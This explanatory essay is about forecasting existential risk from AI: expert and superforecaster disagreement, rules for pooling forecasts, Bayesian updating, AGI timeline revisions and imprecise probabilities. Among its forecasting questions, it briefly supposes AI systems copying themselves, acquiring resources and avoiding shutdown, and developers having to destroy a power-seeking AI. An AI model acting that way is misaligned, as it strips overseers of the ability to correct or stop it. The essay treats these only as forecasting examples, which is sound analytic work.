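Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Only about 30 AI experts answered. The groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 37 for 2050 but only 8 for 2100, so part of the disagreement seems to be about timing.

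Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable would answer the same way. Their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without some bias.

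The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback, and another had wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score yet

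The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Participants whose predictions came closest to the others' actual forecasts scored best.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler version with two separate teams of skilled forecasters. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has good reason to do the same, since careful research is the best way to predict that team's median.

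The method can fail if people expect little effort from each other. Suppose three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any research, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Answering zero stops working if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer and knows that one of the three always does that research. Forecasters may still leave out evidence they think the other team hasn't seen, or copy a bias they expect it to have.

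In an experiment in June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, and another that its forecasts would be scored against those of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. The two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups beat a third that had no reward for accuracy. When the researchers also scored the ranges people gave, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better. On short-range questions, reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people nearly as well as scoring against outcomes, but the experiment can't show whether it makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

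In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal score, were less worried about AI. The median risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence, partly because those groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have known one another's views for years.

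Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If all the participants underestimate AI, the best score goes to whoever most accurately predicts the underestimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, describes an alternative called Bayesian truth serum, which also rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This gives people a reason to state an unusual view honestly, but it still scores their answers only against other people's answers.

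### What a closer look at the disagreement found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

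| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100: before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same: after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

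The debate contributed little to the small convergence in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The crux that would reduce disagreement most, though by only about 5%, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

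For example, in one pair of participants, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would hardly change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5%, so the gap would widen. If they didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected gap only about one percentage point smaller than the original.

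The deeper disagreement was about what to assume before seeing any evidence. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. A sceptic therefore wants proof that AI will be catastrophic, while a concerned participant wants proof that people can remain safe alongside AI much more capable than they are. The median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2% if experts chosen by their own side agreed by 2030 that a theoretical solution to alignment should work. The median sceptic would not change their forecast in response to the same news.

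Pooling forecasts is unsuitable for some kinds of disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Pooling can help when people disagree about facts and causes. But if two forecasters mean different things by "catastrophe", the average of their probabilities isn't the probability of either event.

### Four ways to combine the numbers

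The simplest rule is the *arithmetic mean*, which adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters. The *median* is the middle forecast. The *geometric mean of odds*, which produced Bates's estimate of 1.6%, has this formula for n forecasters:

pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

The tournament's two medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, correspond to odds of 0.00381 and 0.0309. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 1.7%.

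*Extremizing* makes a pooled forecast more confident, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The table uses a power of 1.5 as an example.

| | Tournament (0.38% and 3%) | Collaboration, final medians (0.12% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, extremized | 0.11% | 0.23% |

The choice between the two means matters much more for the collaboration, because its groups' forecasts are further apart. But neither figure for the collaboration is a good estimate of the risk, since the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed.

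The arithmetic mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the right model but can't tell which. The same rule applies to averaging over parameters inside a model. If the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right, the risk is half of 0.38% plus half of 3%, or 1.69%.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when each forecast already takes everything into account, including the chance of being wrong. It also has the advantage that, when everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, the result is the same whether the forecaster pools before or after updating. Suppose the evidence is 50 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The superforecasters' 0.38% then rises to 16% and the experts' 3% to 61%. The geometric mean of odds is 35% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 38% if people update first and 46% if the forecaster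 pools first.

This inconsistency may be justified. If only one group has the right model, the evidence also makes the experts more likely to be that group, because they expected such evidence more than the superforecasters did. Only the 46% includes this shift in trust, not the 38%. Anyone who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore recalculate the weights whenever new evidence arrives.

The median is useful when a few answers may be careless or mistyped, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses it for its main results. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, even when the people who gave them know something important.

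### Why shared information matters

A coin example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, shows when extremizing helps. A coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two people each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip, so any average of their forecasts is 2/3. But together they have seen two heads, so the right forecast is 3/4, which extremizing with a power of about 1.6 would produce.

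If both people had watched the *same* flip, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 2/3 would be right. Someone who sees only their forecasts can't tell whether they watched the same flip. More generally, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the more information forecasters share, the less one should extremize, and that sometimes one should make the average less extreme instead. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

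The tournament's participants had discussed their evidence for months, so there is little reason to extremize their forecasts. Doing so with a power of 1.5 also gives 0.11%, which is strange because it is lower than either group's median. Raising odds to a power moves a forecast away from 50%, as if everyone had given extinction a 50% chance before looking at the evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden instead move the average away from what people would have believed without their private information. Their approach, applied to odds with the same power of 1.5, raises the pooled forecast from 1.1% to about 3.5% if that starting belief was 0.1%, but lowers it to about 0.3% if the starting belief was 10%. Sceptics and concerned participants disagree about the starting belief, so the forecaster can't be sure whether extremizing should raise or lower the pooled forecast.

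### What resolved questions show

The table compares the rules by average Brier score, where lower is better, on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

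The geometric mean of odds did better than the median and the arithmetic mean, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching between these methods. Extremizing also helped, although the analyst chose the power that worked best on the same questions used to test it. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident in the site's early years, and extremizing corrects underconfidence, so it could make forecasts worse in a group that is already confident enough.

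These results give little guidance on pooling forecasts of extinction. Metaculus limited forecasts to between 1% and 99%, so the comparison couldn't test how to pool one person's 20% with another's one in a million. It also covered hundreds of questions on many subjects, where errors in different directions partly cancel out. A forecaster pooling views on AI catastrophe has only one question, and most of the people answering it have read the same arguments.

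### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that very low probabilities can contain real information. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with good evidence gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.3%, reflecting the strength of the insider's evidence.

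The case against the geometric mean of odds is that people often can't tell very small probabilities apart. If three people give forecasts of one in a million, 0.1% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 10%, the median is 0.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.08%. If the first person changes their answer to one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean and median stay practically the same, but the geometric mean of odds becomes 100 times smaller. That would be reasonable if the person had evidence a million times stronger, but nobody has such evidence about AI in 2100.

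Answers this small can also depend on the format of the question. A comment on the tournament's announcement points out that the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the format probably affected superforecasters and experts less, but had no test to show by how much. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million. The same change by one person in a group of 11 would nearly double the group's geometric mean of odds.

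For human extinction from AI, the arithmetic mean therefore seems the better default for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, especially if a few people give extremely low probabilities. But a single careless answer of 90% can dominate it. Whichever rule a forecaster uses, it helps to ask people with extreme answers to explain them before averaging.

### Whose forecasts should count for more

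The forecaster also has to choose weights. A weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight, and a weighted geometric mean does the same with the logarithms of the odds. The table shows the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 pooled with different weights.

| Weight on superforecasters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
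| 25% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The choice of weights affects the pooled forecast here at least as much as the choice between the two means. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one on this question, so counting every person equally would give roughly the first row. The equal weights in the second row count each group as a single forecaster, which makes sense if people within a group mostly share the same information.

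Good evidence supports favouring superforecasters on short-range questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small groups of elite forecasters clearly outperformed groups of less accomplished forecasters that were three times as large. This advantage was much larger than the difference between polls and prediction markets. But superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years.

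The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks in the tournament are a reason to trust them more on when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to trust them more on whether it will kill people. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of their disagreement about AI probably comes from general views of how fragile the world is rather than from knowledge of AI.

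A third option is to favour people with strong forecasting records who have also studied AI closely. One reader of the tournament's announcement noted that some of the best performers in recent public contests, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because their own estimate was high. Neither side did better on the tournament's short-range questions.

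Experts also aren't a random sample of the people who could have become experts. Suppose 1,000 equally capable people look into AI risk, and 900 put it at 1% while 100 put it at 20%. Their average is 2.9%. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second then go to work on AI safety, the field will have 18 people who say 1% and 40 who say 20%, for an average of about 14%. The specialists' average is almost five times that of the original 1,000, even though nobody has learned anything new.

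Selection of this kind may have affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Selection can also favour optimists, since people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work at the companies building it. Superforecasters are selected too, for doing well on questions where dramatic change was usually the wrong answer, which may make them too slow to expect it.

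Selection for concern about AI probably doesn't explain all of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey, whose careers don't depend on how large the risk is, qualified by their publications, whatever they thought of the risk. Their median for extinction or something similar was 5%, higher than the tournament experts' 3%. The comparison is rough because the survey's question covered more than extinction and the respondents spent far less time on their answers.

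## Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

New evidence will soon give a forecaster reasons to change even a carefully estimated probability. They can't know in advance whether the evidence will raise or lower their estimate, but probability theory constrains how they should expect it to move.

### Why the expected change is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. They also think there is a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear next year, which would raise their estimate to 30%. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If the sign doesn't appear, their estimate has to fall to 5%, because today's credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later:

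0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The expected change is therefore zero. A fall can still be more likely than a rise, as it is here, but then the possible rise must be larger than the possible fall. A forecaster who expects their risk estimate to be higher next year, on average, should raise it now.

Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in November 2026, when many people moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying about their own pace. Anyone who was nearly sure that METR would confirm those statements should already have moved their forecast most of the way. The complaint is less fair to people who had real doubts about the statements, since they learned something new from the assessment.

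### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test of whether someone changes their mind too much. They measure movement by squaring each change in a credence p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster,

expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

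In the example above, the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01. The uncertainty starts at 0.09 and ends at either 0.21 or 0.0475, for an expected 0.08, so the expected fall is also 0.01. The two amounts are equal because, for a single change from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, so 2p − 1 is fixed, and the expected value of p − q is zero, which makes the expected difference zero.

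No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected movement from start to resolution equals the starting value of p(1 − p). From 10% that is 0.09, and a single swing from 10% to 40% produces that much movement, since 0.3² = 0.09. Such a swing doesn't prove the forecaster made a mistake, because 0.09 is an average over everything that might happen. If the forecaster learned the answer all at once, the credence would drop to zero 90% of the time, a movement of 0.01, and jump to 100% the other 10%, a movement of 0.81. Weighted by those probabilities, the two movements average 0.09.

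If forecasts regularly move too much, that suggests people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew, while too little movement suggests they underreact or cling to their first impression. Augenblick and Rabin tested more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement on average. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

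*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters regularly see weak evidence, such as new models' benchmark scores, and only occasionally see something as informative as METR's assessment. If they share this bias, they should react less to the scores and more to the assessment.

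One person's forecasts on one question can rarely show a bias. Movement, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, is never negative, so an unbiased forecaster's movement can reach 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, that threshold is 1.8, which would take twenty swings of 30 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin prove lower thresholds, but for a forecaster who starts at 50%, the lowest is still about eight times the expected movement. They also show that too little movement on one question never proves a mistake. A fair test needs many resolved questions, and few long-range questions about AI have resolved.

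### How two forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI. The last row of the table applies the roughly 1.5-year shift that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
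| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the AI Futures Project said its dates had moved only slightly earlier. In November, both men expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

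Some of these changes were responses to data. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 partly because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In early 2026, AI agents were improving at programming faster than the team had expected, and Anthropic's coding tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The November change came mainly from METR's assessment.

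Fast progress can also be evidence for later dates if it is slower than a forecaster expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, such as reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon's doubling time did shorten, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135, but there was no very large jump, which was evidence against the fastest scenarios.

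Other changes came from rebuilding models. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, after corrections to the old timelines model, evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and early results from the new model. Here too, a forecaster who expects the next correction to make the dates later should already have moved them.

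Lifland doesn't remember exactly why he moved his forecast from 2050 to 2038, the largest change in his record. He attributes part of his next move, to 2035, to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Their views may have been informative, but he can't now check how much. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down the reason for each change when they make it.

Changed definitions account for some of the apparent movement. Kokotajlo's first forecast of 2030, made in November 2020, was for a "point of no return", and his 2018 median was reconstructed later from a 30% chance by 2040. The team's decision in August 2026 to assume no slowdowns could also move a date earlier without any new evidence. Newspapers added to the confusion in early 2026 by comparing the team's old *most likely* year, 2027, with its new *median*.

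### Why a median date can drift

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The streak is weak evidence of underreaction, partly because the rule about expected changes applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date.

If a forecaster gives AGI a fixed 2% chance of arriving each year, their median arrival date is always about 34 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. The forecaster knows in advance that this year's shift is 98% likely, but their reasoning is still sound. Their probability of AGI by 2050 has an expected change of zero, because the likely small fall if the year passes without AGI offsets the unlikely jump to 100% if AGI arrives.

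A median can also move a long way when credences hardly change. If a forecaster puts 49% on 2028 and 51% on 2050, the median is 2050. Moving two percentage points to the earlier date makes the median 2028.

The *average* arrival date does have an expected change of zero, but Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement in an average is suspicious by itself. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are strange for a probability but could be normal for a quantity that can range from −1,000 to 1,000. To judge the swings in an average date, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date.

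New evidence can make a forecast less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about the date of the Automated Coder, and the project answered that on average it should. But if the milestone starts to look further away, uncertainty may grow because the probability spreads over more years.

The movement test works better on probabilities for a fixed date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raises his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The squared change is about 0.02, less than a fifth of the 0.13 expected from a starting point of 15%. Nearly doubling a probability can therefore be ordinary, although Greenblatt calls his own guesses unstable.

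### Weighing a new piece of evidence

Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's August model. A forecaster can't tell from that figure alone how far to change their credence in a claim, because evidence that is equally unlikely whether the claim is true or false should leave the credence unchanged.

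Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. They think a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 has a 10% chance of occurring if the researcher will arrive by then and a 2% chance if not, so its overall chance is about 4%. If the speed-up occurs, the likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds of arrival from 1:3 to 5:3, which is a probability of about 63%.

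This calculation treats the speed-up as certain, but METR's estimate of it is imprecise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure for how much faster Anthropic's models are improving ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's view that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is also tentative.

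Suppose METR always reports a real speed-up of this size, but has a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. The chance of such a report is then 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5% if the claim is true, and 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.9% if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.1, and the credence rises only to about 41%. When a result is very unlikely, even a small chance of a false report can make up much of the probability of seeing it reported.

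Forecasters should estimate how likely a result is if a view is right, and how likely it is if the view is wrong, before they see the result. Afterwards, it is easy to think that a favoured view predicted it.

### Which early questions are worth asking

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions whose early answers would be most informative about AI's long-range risks. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that might happen before then, usually at three successive dates, and estimated how much each would change that chance. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.

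The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how much its answer should change a person's forecast on average. They expressed it as a share of the person's total uncertainty about extinction.

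Questions about dramatic but very unlikely events score low on this measure. The warning sign in the first example had a 20% chance of appearing and would raise the risk from 10% to 30%. Learning whether it appeared would, on average, reduce the uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), from 0.09 to 0.08, or by 11%. For an event with a 1% chance that would raise the risk to 60%, the reduction would be only about 3%.

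The table shows the five most informative questions in the study's main comparison.

| Event | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's access to money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level, by 2030 | 1.68% |
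| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions are easy to beat on this measure, because people choose them for being interesting in themselves rather than for how informative they are about extinction.

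Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved, and it concerns a disaster that might not happen until mid-century. The scores also depend on eight people's guesses, many of which took under a minute. Interviewed experts cared more about alignment and advanced capabilities, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, so a different panel could rank the questions differently. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onward whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

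### What to watch for takeoff speed

The most useful indicator of takeoff speed now is probably whether AI's contribution to AI research keeps growing. METR has measured that contribution at one company, and forecasters disagree about what will happen next. Its growth rate matters as well as its level. Lifland and colleagues' model gave later dates when it was also fitted to the smaller speed-up in May.

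Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if better software alone has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

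Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed today at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Hiring can't increase total labour fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. If progress stays at twice its old rate for another year, that would suggest AI's contribution is still growing. A further large acceleration would suggest that the gains are compounding, and a return to the old pace would suggest a bottleneck.

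For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, meaning less than a year from automated AI research to superintelligence. They might also think the next measurement has a 60% chance of showing a large further acceleration if takeoff will be fast, and a 15% chance if it will be slow. Seeing that acceleration would raise their 40% to about 73%, and not seeing it would lower it to about 24%. If uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the measurement would remove about 22% of it on average.

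Comparable measurements at OpenAI and Google would also be valuable, since the lower estimate with other companies' models leaves open whether the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. It would also help to know whether research keeps accelerating when computing power for experiments grows slowly, because this would test the main reason to expect a bottleneck.

Further success on tasks with clear answers should now barely change a forecaster's credence. Greenblatt already expects that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of a class of easily checked software tasks that would take people years or decades. People who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one could both have predicted such a result, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. AI's performance on tasks without clear answers is more informative, particularly outside AI research, where takeoff could still slow down.

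## Whether a single number should express the uncertainty

A forecaster who averages, pools and revises carefully ends up with one probability, such as the 16% chance of catastrophe that the illustrative tree gave for a takeoff. Some people would state that number and act on it, some would give only a range, and others would plan without probabilities.

### Stating a number and how firmly to hold it

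The case for a precise number starts with the need to make decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion disaster. If only money matters, the measure is worth buying when the disaster has more than a 5% chance of happening. A government deciding whether to buy it is in effect judging whether the probability is above 5%. If the government refuses to name a probability, it still makes this judgement, but others will find it harder to check.

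*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) argues that forecasters whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37, not "roughly 0.4", even if they are very uncertain. Rounding loses information, and the errors can grow when a forecaster multiplies several estimates. For example, rounding the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps to the nearest 10%, with halves rounded up, raises the product from 5.1% to 6.3%.

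When researchers rounded superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10%, the forecasts became measurably less accurate. Other forecasters' scores didn't get measurably worse, though Lewis suspects there was a loss too small to detect. Still, a forecast of 37% can sound more reliable than it is. Lewis suggests keeping the number and adding its *resilience*, meaning how little the forecaster expects it to change with more thought or evidence.

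Two forecasts can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence should change them. For example, one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 flips, while another has never been flipped and every bias is equally likely. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. If each then lands heads three times in a row, the chance stays at about 50% for the tested coin but rises to 80% for the untested one, by Laplace's rule of succession.

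Resilience changes the value of learning more, but not the value of a bet on the next flip. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $12 on tails loses $1 on average at 50%, so a sensible person declines it with either coin. Watching one flip before deciding can change that decision for the unknown coin. If it lands heads, the chance of another head rises to two-thirds and the bet becomes worth $2.67. The first flip lands heads half the time, so watching it is worth about $1.33. With the tested coin, watching is worth nothing because one more flip won't change the decision.

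AI forecasts are more like the coin of unknown bias, because new evidence can change them a lot. In 2026, a single assessment by METR moved several forecasters' dates by a year or more. This low resilience is a reason to seek better evidence and to prefer reversible decisions, as long as waiting doesn't do too much harm. It isn't a reason to raise or lower the probability itself.

### When the evidence supports only a range

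Many philosophers think that thin evidence doesn't justify any precise probability, even for a perfect reasoner. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing seems to favour a 54% chance over an 18% chance that toothpaste comes next, so a range, such as 10% to 80%, is a natural answer.

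The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a belief held as a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each hold a precise one. For a coin that tests have shown to be fair, every member says about 50%. For an unknown coin, the members can disagree widely, so the range shows how much evidence there is as well as which outcome it favors.

A range of probabilities can leave a decision open. Suppose estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from 2% to 25%, and a measure that would prevent it costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe would. The measure is worth its cost only if the probability is above 10%. Under a common rule for ranges, an action is required only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range, so the government may either pay for the measure or refuse. The government is undecided rather than indifferent, because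 a slightly lower cost wouldn't settle the matter, whereas any discount would persuade someone who was exactly indifferent.

Elga objects that this freedom permits foolish sequences of choices. Someone who puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 10% to 80% gets two offers in a row and knows in advance that both are coming.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average gain at 10% | Average gain at 80% |
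|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the rule allows the person to reject both and give up a guaranteed $5. Nobody with a precise probability would reject both, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but Elga points out that this brings back the precision the range was meant to avoid.

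Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. For example, they could decide on both bets at the start, since every member of the committee prefers taking both to taking neither. But governments seldom know which decisions about AI they will face next year, so they often can't plan this way.

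Ranges can also widen when evidence arrives, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and someone trustworthy says it shows heads if and only if the stranger's next object is toothpaste. The probability of heads then goes from 50% to a range of 10% to 80%, the same range as for toothpaste. Critics often count this against ranges, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories also allows people to become less opinionated as they learn more.

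Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. If a six-sided die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, the share that could have one. Someone who gives a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

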